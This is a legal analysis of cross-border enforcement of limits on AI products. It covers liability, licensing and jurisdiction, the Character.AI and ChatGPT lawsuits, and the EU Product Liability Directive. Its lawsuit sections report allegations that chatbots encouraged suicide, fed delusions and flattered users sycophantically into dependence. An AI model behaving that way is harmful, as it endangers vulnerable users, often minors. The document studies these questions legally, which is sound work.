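# Enforcing hard legal limits on AI products across borders: what liability, product-safety and licensing law offer

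## What a hard legal bound is and how law reaches across a border

A hard legal bound on an AI product is a rule that forbids the product, one of its capabilities or its sale, with a sanction for anyone who breaks it. The ban may be absolute or last only until the supplier meets a condition, such as passing a test or obtaining a permit. Any state can write such a rule for its own territory, but enforcing it is harder because the company that built a model, the servers that run it, its users and its victims may all be in different countries. For most governments, the company is foreign. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for the 2024 AI models that the research organisation Epoch classed as notable: 64.5% came from the United States and 24.2% from China.

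Many of the laws for the most capable models are softer than a hard bound. California's SB 53 and parts of the EU AI Act require developers to disclose how they manage certain risks. A developer that discloses everything has complied, however dangerous its model may be. The fine for not disclosing can be large, but the duty is still soft because the product can stay on sale. Voluntary promises are softer still. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks, and Bengio and colleagues cite research that found that companies had kept earlier promises of this kind unevenly. Disclosure does help harder laws work, because regulators need to know about a capability before they can forbid it.

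### Before use, on the market, after harm

Three bodies of existing law can impose a bound or put pressure behind one. They differ mainly in timing.

Under licensing, nobody may sell a product or carry on an activity without first getting official permission, which the authority can limit, suspend or withdraw. Medicines and airliners are licensed this way. The applicant must show that the product is safe, so a regulator can refuse a new drug without proving that it is dangerous. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a possible regime in which companies would need permission to develop or deploy AI systems especially likely to threaten national security.

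Product-safety law governs goods while they are on the market. Authorities can order a seller to withdraw an unsafe product from sale or recall it from buyers, even if no one has sued. One statute can combine features of product-safety law and licensing. The EU AI Act includes both a conformity assessment before sale and a duty to monitor the product afterwards, as Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) sets out.

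Liability law applies after harm, and the victim usually starts the case. It is not strictly a hard bound, because a company that pays damages may go on selling unless a court also orders it to stop or it agrees in a settlement to change the product. Liability makes harm expensive for the company, but the company cannot pay more than its assets and insurance cover. Beyond that point it is "judgment-proof", and a larger disaster costs it nothing extra. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that a final judgment can take years or even decades, and that most viable claims settle before a court has clarified the law. If forced to choose, they would probably prefer regulation to liability.

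They also give good reasons to want both a hard bound and a general duty of care. The general duty covers new and unforeseen activities without waiting for a legislature, and many courts are harder for an industry to lobby than one agency. Courts also treat the breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of carelessness, so a hard bound makes a victim's case easier to prove. The risk of being sued then gives the company another reason to respect the bound.

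### What counts as a defect

Suppose an electric kettle tips over and scalds its owner. If she sues the maker for negligence, she must show that it failed to take reasonable care, for example by skipping a stability test that other makers run, and that this failure caused her injury. Under strict product liability, she does not have to prove carelessness, but she must still prove that the kettle was defective and that the defect caused the scald. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe American product liability as a mixture of rules, some strict and some close to negligence, that varies from state to state.

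A separate form of strict liability covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and does not require the victim to prove that a product was defective. Some argue that developing frontier AI could conceivably qualify, but courts are reluctant to add new activities to this category.

Lawyers sort defects into three kinds:

- A manufacturing defect is an error in making one item: this kettle left the factory with a loose handle, although the drawings were sound.
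- A design defect runs through the whole product line: every kettle of this model has a lid that falls open when the kettle tips.
- A failure to warn leaves the user ignorant of a danger: the outer wall grows hot enough to burn, and neither the kettle nor its leaflet mentions it.

Copies of an AI model are normally identical, so disputes about AI mostly concern design and warnings. Under the consumer-expectations test, one of the two main tests for design, a court asks whether the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. For example, people expect a kettle's lid to stay closed if the kettle is knocked. The test works less well for a product so new or so opaque that users have no settled expectations of it.

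Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the danger of the design against its usefulness, and often looks for a safer alternative that the maker could reasonably have adopted. For the kettle, that might be a locking lid costing a few pence. Someone injured after following a chatbot's advice would have to identify a safer design, perhaps one with a filter or a different training method, and show that it would have prevented the injury without spoiling the product. The developer holds much of the evidence needed to show this.

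All this assumes that software is a "product". In May 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found few American decisions on the question, and the most common answer seemed to be that software is not a product unless it forms part of a physical object. The EU has since widened its definition to include software.

Bengio and colleagues judge it uncertain whether existing liability law can deal adequately with harm from general-purpose AI. Companies are already subject to tort law (which covers civil wrongs such as negligence), contract law and criminal law, but these are difficult to apply to such harm. Harm is hard to trace to a particular design choice, partly because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk. Responsibility is also spread across the model's developer, the firm that built an application on it, the deployer and the user. AI agents, which carry out tasks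 with less human oversight, add to the uncertainty.

An engineer can show a court the kettle's faulty lid, but researchers often cannot explain how a model got from an input to an output. The kettle's owner also knows what scalded her, but, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, someone whose bank login was stolen with an AI system's help may never learn that AI was involved. If the victim does find out, the developer may argue that it could not have foreseen the criminal's misuse, and some courts would end the case on that ground.

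### Four questions for a claim that crosses a border

Those problems arise even when everyone lives in the same country. Now suppose a woman in country A asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller she can safely take, follows its wrong answer and damages her liver. The developer designed the model in country B and runs it from there.

If a company in A had built the chatbot on the foreign model, she could start by pursuing that company. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) discusses a similar case, in which a Southeast Asian firm builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model. The local deployer's liability is fairly clear, but the foreign developer's is unsettled. Here we assume there is no local deployer, so she must pursue the developer itself. Her claim then depends on the answers to four questions.

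International law is permissive about whether A's law can apply to the developer. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) lists five grounds on which a state may regulate: conduct or intended effects on its territory, the nationality of the person acting, the nationality of the victim, a threat to the state's vital interests, and conduct of universal concern, such as the gravest crimes. A can point to its injured resident and to a service that the developer aimed at its market. B can point to the developer's conduct on its own soil. Both claims may be valid at once, because customary international law has no rule for ranking them, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* explains. The limits that matter are mostly ones that states place on themselves. American courts, for example, presume that a federal statute does not apply abroad unless Congress has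 indicated otherwise. A legislature that wants its law to apply abroad is therefore wise to say so expressly.

*May A's court hear the case?* A statute can cover a foreign company that the local courts have no power to judge. In the United States, the defendant must have enough "minimum contacts" with the state where the court sits to make the lawsuit fair, a standard that the U.S. Department of State's *Enforcement of Judgments* traces to a 1945 Supreme Court decision. A developer that advertises and sells subscriptions in a state is easier to sue there than one whose website is only accessible there. The Helms-Burton Act, for example, lets Americans sue companies, including foreign ones, that profit from property Cuba confiscated. But on 23 July 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of claims under that act against two British corporations because the lower court had no jurisdiction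 over them, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Personal Jurisdiction* reports.

*Which country's law decides the claim?* A court in A can hear a private dispute and still apply the law of B. A traditional rule applies the law of the place where the wrong or the damage occurred, which in this example could mean B, where the developer acted, or A, where the liver damage happened. EU courts follow the Rome II regulation, whose rule for products starts from the law of the victim's home country if the product was on sale there. The choice can decide the case, since one country may treat software as a product and allow generous compensation while the other does neither. Regulators don't face this problem because they enforce their own state's law.

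*Will B's courts enforce a judgment from A?* The claimant may not need them to if the developer has assets in A. If it does not, she has to ask a court in B to recognise the judgment so that she can collect from the developer's assets there.

When B is the United States, her prospects are better than the lack of a treaty suggests. State law mostly governs recognition, and as of May 2026 thirty-eight states had adopted one of two model statutes that presume a foreign money judgment to be valid, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Foreign Judgments*. The developer can still argue that the foreign court lacked jurisdiction by American constitutional standards, that it did not receive proper notice, or that the judgment is repugnant to public policy, though American judges set a high bar for the last argument. A difference between the two countries' laws is not enough to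 meet it, but a foreign rule that presumed causation and gave the defendant no chance to disprove it might be.

The kind of harm also matters. Tran recounts how an Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a bribery scandal. He did not sue. If he had won in Australia and tried to collect in the United States, the SPEECH Act, a 2010 federal statute, would have applied. It bars enforcement of a foreign defamation judgment unless the defendant would also have lost under American free-speech standards. American courts do not ordinarily enforce foreign government fines, so these are harder to collect than private claims.

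### How far the Hague Judgments Convention helps

The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 is the main attempt at a worldwide treaty on enforcing civil judgments abroad. *The Recognition and Enforcement of Judgments (2019 Hague Convention etc.) Regulations 2024*, the British regulations that gave it effect, reproduce its text. A court in one member state must enforce an eligible civil judgment from another without reconsidering who was right. It may refuse only on listed grounds, which include fraud, inadequate notice and manifest conflict with its own public policy. It may also decline to enforce punitive damages.

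A judgment is eligible only if it has one of the connections to the deciding court listed in Article 5. For claims about death, physical injury or damage to tangible property outside a contract, the act that directly caused the harm must have occurred in the country that gave the judgment, wherever the victim suffered it. This is a problem for the woman in A. She could argue that the harmful act was the chatbot's answer, which reached her at home, but the developer will reply that it designed and ran the model in B. She has other routes if the developer kept a branch in A, accepted the court's authority, or argued the merits there without objecting to jurisdiction in time. The treaty is more useful to a victim who sues in the developer's home country and then finds the developer's assets in a third country.

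The Convention's exclusions narrow its scope much further. It does not cover defamation, privacy or intellectual property, so it does not help enforce judgments about a chatbot's false accusations or the misuse of personal data. It also excludes administrative matters, so a regulator cannot use it to enforce a ban or a fine abroad, and it does almost nothing to enforce hard legal bounds, as opposed to compensation.

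Its membership is also narrow. The treaty is in force for the EU (except Denmark), the United Kingdom, Ukraine, Uruguay, Albania, Montenegro and, since 1 June 2026, Andorra, according to the status table kept by the Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), the organisation behind it. It covers a judgment only if the country that issued it and the country asked to enforce it were both parties when the lawsuit began. The United States and China, which produced almost nine in ten of the notable AI models of 2024, are both outside the treaty. The United States signed on 2 March 2022 but had not ratified by September 2026, according to *Convention on the recognition and enforcement of foreign judgments* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. China has not signed. Christophe Bernasconi, who heads the HCCH, told Shao (2026), in *GGI shares similarities with HCCH's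 multilateralism, says HCCH secretary general*, that he hoped China would join more HCCH conventions.

American ratification has been slow partly because enforcing foreign judgments is a matter of state law, and the Senate is wary of treaties that displace it. Coyle (2024) reports in *Recent U.S. Developments Concerning the Hague Judgments Convention and COCA* that in July 2024 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, endorsed ratification on the condition that claimants could still use state law. Ratification would probably change little for foreign victims collecting in America, where most states already presume in favour of enforcing their judgments, but Americans collecting abroad might gain more. The U.S. Department of State says that no judgments treaty is in force between the United States and any other country, and attributes this largely to a perception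 abroad that American awards are excessive.

### What a state can take hold of

A state that cannot rely on B's courts has to look for something within its own reach, or else for help from B's government. Its possible levers are these:

- Local assets, such as bank accounts or money that customers owe, which a court can seize.
- A local office or representative, on whom authorities can serve orders and whom the law may make answerable for the supplier.
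- Goods at customs, which officers can stop at the border.
- Intermediaries such as app stores, payment firms and internet providers, which can cut a supplier off from its users.
- Cooperation from the home state, whose authorities can act against the supplier directly.

Cooperation from the home state can help a foreign government avoid some of the obstacles it meets in court. Some US legal-assistance treaties provide for the enforcement of fines, and a federal statute of 2000 lets certain governments ask the US Attorney General to seek enforcement of a confiscation order. The Attorney General may decline, so this route, unlike seizing local assets, depends on the home state's agreement.

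The other levers depend on how the product reaches its users. Customs officers can hold a shipment of talking toys. A chatbot on a foreign server doesn't go through customs, so the state has to work through the firms that carry it, sell it or collect its fees. If a user runs a downloaded open-weight model at home, there may be no supplier left to cut off.

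## The lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI over harm to chatbot users

Since October 2024, bereaved families and injured users have asked American courts to treat chatbots as defective products. The best-known suits are against Character Technologies, whose app Character.AI lets people talk with invented characters, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Judges have so far decided mainly whether and where these cases may proceed, and have said little about who should win.

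### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell, killed himself. He had been using the company's app, Character.AI, to talk to a chatbot based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia alleges that he became addicted to the app, fell in love with the chatbot and took its replies as encouragement to die.

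Judge Anne Conway refused the company's request to dismiss the case on 21 May 2025. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) summarises her order. At this stage of an American lawsuit, the judge assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and decides only whether the law would then offer a remedy. Conway therefore did not decide what caused Sewell's death.

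Conway's main difficulty was that courts do not generally treat ideas, words or images as products. A publisher, for example, is not normally strictly liable for a book that contains dangerous advice. She therefore treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned "ideas or expressions within the app". The defects included the lack of an age check and of a proper way to report trouble.

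The law professor Eric Goldman calls this division nonsensical in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He argues that designing an app is itself a form of expression, and that nobody can explain what is wrong with the design without discussing what the app shows its users. His objection is stronger against a claim that a chatbot flatters its users, which requires quoting the chatbot's messages, than against a claim about a missing age check, which Garcia can describe without quoting any.

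The company also invoked the First Amendment, which protects free speech under the US Constitution. It relied mainly on its users' right to receive speech, and less on any right to publish. Conway agreed that it could assert its users' rights, but said she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". She thought the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. Several free-speech advocates disagreed sharply. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by a group that litigates for free speech, calls her analysis cursory, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that she was wrong. Goldman argues that strings of words are speech by definition, and that the only real question is whose speech they are. The critics are probably right on that narrow point, but it would not settle the case,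 since people can be liable for some kinds of speech, such as fraud.

Garcia also sued Google, where engineers had first built the underlying model. Conway let her argue that Google was liable as a component maker, just as a supplier of faulty brakes may be liable for a car crash. Goldman fears that this reasoning could make any developer that licenses a model to an app company strictly liable for whatever the app does. That would help victims, because a small app company may have few assets, or none in the victim's country, while the developer may have plenty.

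A defendant in federal court has no automatic right to immediately appeal such a ruling, and in July 2025 Conway refused permission for an early appeal. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, about 15 months after Garcia sued and, as Mondaq notes, before the court had reached the merits. No appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, and it does not bind other judges.

In the meantime, Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. This is the kind of limit a hard legal rule would impose, but the company adopted it itself. The change can't be attributed to the Garcia case alone, because other families were also suing by then and politicians were pressing for rules.

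### The ChatGPT cases in California

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. That August his parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods and "pulled Adam deeper into a dark and hopeless place" (complaint quoted in Los Angeles Times, 2025). Seven more suits against OpenAI followed on 6 November. The claimants allege that the company released its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users and flatter them (Fortune, 2025).

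On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court approved a request to coordinate 12 such suits (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). The proceeding, JCCP 5431, is called the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. One judge now handles the cases' shared pretrial work, such as disputes over evidence, but each family keeps its own claim. OpenAI supported the request, while Raine's parents, who had the oldest case, opposed it. Murphy also paused all 12 cases until a judge was assigned to run them.

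The lawyers who asked for coordination set out what they think is wrong with ChatGPT. They blame five features for making users psychologically dependent:

- a memory that stores intimate details from earlier conversations
- human-like mannerisms that imitate empathy
- sycophancy
- a tendency to keep the conversation going
- availability at any hour, which lets the chatbot take the place of other people

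The claim is difficult partly because many customers like these features. The lawyers also allege that OpenAI tested the product too little and failed to warn users. All eight suits in their original request are about GPT-4o. Five concern deaths, and three concern people who survived, with what the lawyers call AI-related delusional disorder.

Four of the eight also rely on a California criminal statute against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. Van der Merwe and colleagues explained that breaching a safety statute helps to prove carelessness. But it would be hard to show that OpenAI acted deliberately if nobody there knew about the conversation.

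Liability was still undecided at the end of 2026. According to Mondaq, the court in Raine had not resolved whether OpenAI owed a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused the death. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* still treated whether the law could hold the company responsible as an open question. Lawyers filed four more suits on 14 October and expect them to join the proceeding.

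In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in California state court, alleging that ChatGPT had fed his paranoid delusions, as Fortune (2025) reported. About three weeks later Soelberg's estate sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the second suit under the Colorado River doctrine, which sometimes allows a federal court to defer to a similar case in state court.

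On 13 April 2026, Judge Seeborg refused to halt the federal suit while the state case continued, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that the state case might not resolve the federal one, because whether ChatGPT's design led Soelberg to kill his mother is a different question from whether it led him to kill himself. He decided only that both suits could go on at once, so OpenAI must defend the same design before two judges, who may disagree.

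### Four defences and the replies to them

OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). If the judge agrees that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, strict product liability does not apply and the families have to prove negligence. Courts in California have approached this question differently in social media cases. In 2023 a state judge dismissed a negligent-design claim against Meta because Facebook was more like a service than a product. The same year, a federal judge hearing claims that social media apps addict teenagers considered separately whether each disputed feature was a product.

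Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, see American courts moving towards the second approach and read Conway's ruling as part of that trend. Under this approach, a family needs to show only that, for example, a parental control does the same job as a safety catch, not that all software is a product. Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, is less sure that courts will extend strict liability to language models, because they have usually treated software as a service. The EU's wider definition of a product avoids that doubt.

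*OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026, in a group of cases about a school shooting in Canada, OpenAI argued that conversations with AI chatbots deserve the same First Amendment protection as books and video games. American courts have long rejected suits that blame books, films or games for a death, so the comparison helps the company. The families reply that they are attacking the design and not any idea. They can also point out that an author writes the same words for every reader, whereas a chatbot may be replying to someone who has just mentioned suicide. No appeal court has yet decided whether that difference matters.

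A chatbot company could invoke Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that bars civil claims against online services for publishing content that someone else provided. This defence works well for a social network, whose users write the posts. A chatbot's replies come from the company's own model, so the company would have to argue that they are someone else's content. That argument would be hard to reconcile with a claim that the replies are the company's own protected speech. Character Technologies relied on its users' right to listen, an argument that doesn't require the company to say who is speaking. Claimants can get around the statute by suing over design features rather than particular content.

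A defendant can argue that the user's own act caused the harm. Courts have often treated a suicide or a crime as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation. But in California, Ayanian explains, a defendant's conduct need only have been a "substantial factor" in the harm, not the only cause. The families also argue that suicide was a foreseeable result of the design. Raine's parents say that OpenAI's systems had recorded what their son was discussing.

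Causation is harder to prove when a user attacks somebody else. A woman has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

The Canadian cases are a harder test of that answer. OpenAI's safety system had flagged the shooter's account for conversations about gun violence, and the company closed the account in June 2025, eight months before the attack. The claimants say two employees who reviewed the account recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says the threat did not meet its threshold for telling the police.

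Knowing about a danger does not by itself create a legal duty to warn strangers. Mark Stacey, whose wife died in the shooting, therefore relies on a California decision that psychotherapists must protect people their patients threaten, and argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

### What would a safer chatbot look like?

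A family that defeats all four defences still has to show that the design was defective. California makes this easier than many states do. Under *Barker v. Lull*, a 1978 California Supreme Court decision, once claimants show that a design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Raine's parents also rely on the consumer-expectations test. In practice, though, a jury will want to know what OpenAI should have done differently.

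A model's replies are hard to trace to particular design choices, so a family cannot easily prove that a different training method would have prevented a death. An expert could run the recorded conversation through a retrained model a thousand times and count the dangerous replies, which could show that the new model was safer on average. That is weaker evidence that it would have prevented a particular death, because after a different first reply the user would probably have written something else, and the rest of the conversation would have been different.

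Controls around the model are a more promising target. Raine's parents say OpenAI could already detect and stop dangerous conversations, direct users to help, and flag messages for a person to review. They point out that it uses the same technology to block requests for copyrighted material, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports. This is a strong argument that a safer design was feasible, because a company can hardly call a tool impractical if it already uses it.

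It is weaker on whether the tool would have worked. A request for song lyrics is much easier to recognise than a suicidal teenager, who may claim to be writing a novel. A filter that is too sensitive would also cut off novelists, nurses and people who feel better after talking. Blocking a user also does not always prevent harm. After OpenAI banned the Canadian shooter's account, the shooter opened a second one, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026).

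The best comparison may be with the developer's other versions of the same model. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days, saying it had made the model too sycophantic. So the company could detect and reduce sycophancy. The families would still have to show that the version their relatives used was more sycophantic than it needed to be, and that a less sycophantic one would have made a difference.

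The families' lawyers expect to question at least 20 OpenAI staff and collect terabytes of the company's records. Ulmer and colleagues, of the law firm BakerHostetler, warn that this process can badly hurt a company even if it would have won the case, because it may have to hand over its internal tests and risk assessments. That puts pressure on it to settle.

### Suing over what the company promised

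American states can also sue under consumer-protection laws, which forbid unfair or deceptive business practices. Their attorneys general don't have to wait for an injured person to sue. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The eight share lawyers, and their complaints share long passages of text, but each state sued separately in its own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states cite OpenAI's rating of its app for ages 12 or 13 and above, and its promise to spend more of its computing power on safety research, which they say it broke. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

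The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, is at an earlier stage. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and a rival developer, Anthropic, over possible violations, according to an October CBS News report, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not mean the FTC has concluded that either company broke the law.

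A false safety claim can be much easier to prove than a defect. Suppose a company tells parents that its chatbot is safe for 13-year-olds, but its own tests show that the chatbot often discusses self-harm with users that age. A state can use the test results to show that the claim was false. It does not need to establish that software is a product, design a better model or show why a particular child died. The company's usual defences are also weaker, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising and Section 230 does not cover a company's own statements about its product.

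A vague assurance such as "we take safety seriously" may be too general to count as deceptive. Parties can also dispute what counts as marketing. Conway let Garcia proceed with a claim under Florida's consumer-protection statute, partly because Character.AI offered characters labelled "Psychologist" and "Therapist". Goldman thinks these labels were part of the fiction, not advertisements.

The bigger problem for setting a hard limit is that a company can cure a deception by changing what it says. If OpenAI stopped calling ChatGPT suitable for teenagers, it would end the deception without changing the chatbot. To get the chatbot itself changed, a state would need to show that the practice was unfair as well as misleading, or negotiate changes in a settlement.

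### Foreign victims in an American court

In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI in a California state court over her daughter's suicide, according to Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. One of the 14 October suits is on behalf of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Rabieh, Lebanon. His father told KQED that ChatGPT had led his son to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer.

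These families are suing where the developer is based, so they avoid two of the obstacles that the woman with the painkiller faced. A California court clearly has power over a company headquartered in San Francisco. If the families win, they can collect from OpenAI's assets there without asking another country to recognise the judgment. American law also lets them demand far more of a company's internal documents than most legal systems do.

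In return, foreign claimants face American defences, including the First Amendment. The court may still apply the law of their own country to some questions. It may also dismiss the case under *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets a judge with jurisdiction leave a dispute to a more suitable court elsewhere. The judge first asks whether the other country's courts are available and can offer a real remedy. If so, the judge weighs practical matters, such as where the witnesses and documents are and whether the court can compel them, and public ones, such as which country has the greater interest in the dispute and whose law applies. Federal courts give less weight to a foreign claimant's choice of an American court than to a local claimant's.

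The main test of this doctrine for AI is the litigation over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old who had used ChatGPT killed eight people, six of them at a school. In April, victims' families filed the first seven suits in federal court in San Francisco, alleging negligence and the supply of a defective product (Michigan Public, 2026). Thirty more suits followed on 2 September, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), and by November there were 41.

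OpenAI wants the cases heard in British Columbia. It argues that the shooting raises questions about the province's police, schools, mental-health care and gun laws, and that much of the evidence about causation is there, beyond the reach of a California subpoena, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). The families answered on 5 November that nearly everyone who reviewed the shooter's account worked in California. They also said that some of them could recover little more than funeral costs under British Columbia's wrongful-death rules.

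Both sides have a point, because the cases concern two sets of events. The decision not to call the police was made at OpenAI, while the question of what the police would have done with a warning concerns British Columbia. The argument about compensation is less likely to succeed on its own, since the US Supreme Court held in 1981 that less generous foreign law is not normally a reason to keep a case, unless the foreign remedy is so poor as to be no remedy at all. If the cases are dismissed, the families may still be able to sue in Canada. American judges often dismiss a case only on condition that the company accepts the foreign court's jurisdiction, so the families would not have to argue about jurisdiction there.

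One of the 41 claimants is the government of British Columbia. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said in September that OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). So a government with its own courts and police sued in California alongside its own citizens. The case may at least bring out the facts. In December OpenAI lost an attempt to keep the chat logs secret (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*).

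OpenAI has argued the reverse in Ontario, where Canadian news publishers are suing it for using their articles to train ChatGPT. It said that it did no business in the province and that the case belonged in the United States, as Osman (2025) reported. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, since training a model and failing to report a user are different acts in different places. A judge dropped four of the OpenAI defendants but let the rest of the case proceed, according to Barry Sookman's website (2025). The province's Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal in November 2026, as The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026) reports. If the publishers win, they may still have to collect in the United States.

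## The EU's new Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the EU's new Product Liability Directive, counts software as a product and makes its manufacturer strictly liable for harm caused by a defect. It replaces a 1985 directive. Claimants in the EU will soon be able to use strict product liability without first having to persuade a judge that software is a product, which the families suing OpenAI in California have to do for ChatGPT.

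The Directive helps cross-border enforcement because it often gives victims someone inside the EU to sue when the manufacturer is outside it. Like other liability law, however, it does not set a hard legal limit.

### When the rules start, and where

A directive requires member states to change their own laws, a step called transposition. The European Commission proposed this one on 28 September 2022 (Wery, *Responsabilité des dommages créés par l'IA*, 2022). The EU adopted it in October 2024 and gave member states until 9 December 2026 to transpose it. It covers products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", which left products launched that day covered by neither the old rules nor the new ones. A correction has since closed this gap, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

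Most member states are late in writing the directive into national law. In August 2026, Reed Smith counted three that had done so: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. The German parliament passed its law in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), and the law applies from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). At least four of the 27 states had therefore adopted national laws by early December. Sweden's parliament planned to vote on 25 November on a law that would start on 1 January 2027, more than three weeks after the deadline (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). France had not published a draft by August.

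The delay matters because a directive binds states, and a citizen cannot normally enforce it directly against a private company. Until France acts, its courts must apply the existing French rules, which date from 1998, and interpret them in line with the Directive as far as their wording allows. Someone who loses a case because France was late could in principle claim compensation from the French state.

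An app's launch date can be hard to determine. A chatbot that reached the market in 2024 stays under the old law until somebody substantially modifies it. Unless product-safety law sets its own threshold, a modification is substantial if it makes the product riskier and changes its performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee. A software update or an AI system's continuous learning can meet this test. Replacing a chatbot's model with a far more capable one might therefore bring the chatbot under the new rules, but fixing a spelling error would not.

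### Software as a product

Software counts as a product under the Directive whether the user installs it, opens it in a browser or pays for it by subscription. Free software also counts if a company supplies it in the course of business. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is "a software-based service" would therefore not help it under the Directive.

The Directive still does not cover services as such. But a digital service that a product needs in order to work, such as the live traffic data in a navigation system, counts as a component of that product.

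Information is not a product either, and this exception could complicate chatbot cases. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could argue that a wrong painkiller dose is also just information. The user would answer that the company's software generated the dose while running, and could point to the Directive's recitals (its explanatory preamble), which recognise that software can cause damage "through its execution". No court has decided the point, but the user probably has the better argument, because the Directive would otherwise do little about chatbots even though the recitals name AI systems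 as products.

### What makes software defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court asks what the public at large may expect, not what this particular user expected. This is close to the American consumer-expectations test, and the claimant does not have to design a safer alternative. The court considers all the circumstances, including:

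- the product's design, labelling and instructions
- reasonably foreseeable use, including the careless behaviour of children
- the needs of the people the product is meant for
- its ability to learn or acquire new features after sale
- the likely effect of other products used with it
- mandatory safety requirements, and any recall

A manufacturer cannot avoid liability for an otherwise defective product by adding a warning, so a notice that "this chatbot can make mistakes" will not settle a case. According to the recitals, a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for the resulting harm, even if the system learned that behaviour on its own.

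The manufacturer keeps a "development risk" defence. It escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant. AI developers will find this hard to prove when outside researchers have already published examples of the same failure. Member states may keep existing laws that exclude the defence, and Finland plans to do so.

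Under the old law, a manufacturer could usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The new Directive removes that defence when the defect comes from software, or from a missing safety update, within the manufacturer's control. A company that leaves a dangerous security hole open may have to pay for the resulting harm, although the Directive doesn't require it to issue updates. If it issues the update and the owner carelessly fails to install it, a court can reduce or refuse compensation. A chatbot that runs on its developer's servers stays under the developer's control, so the old defence will rarely help the developer.

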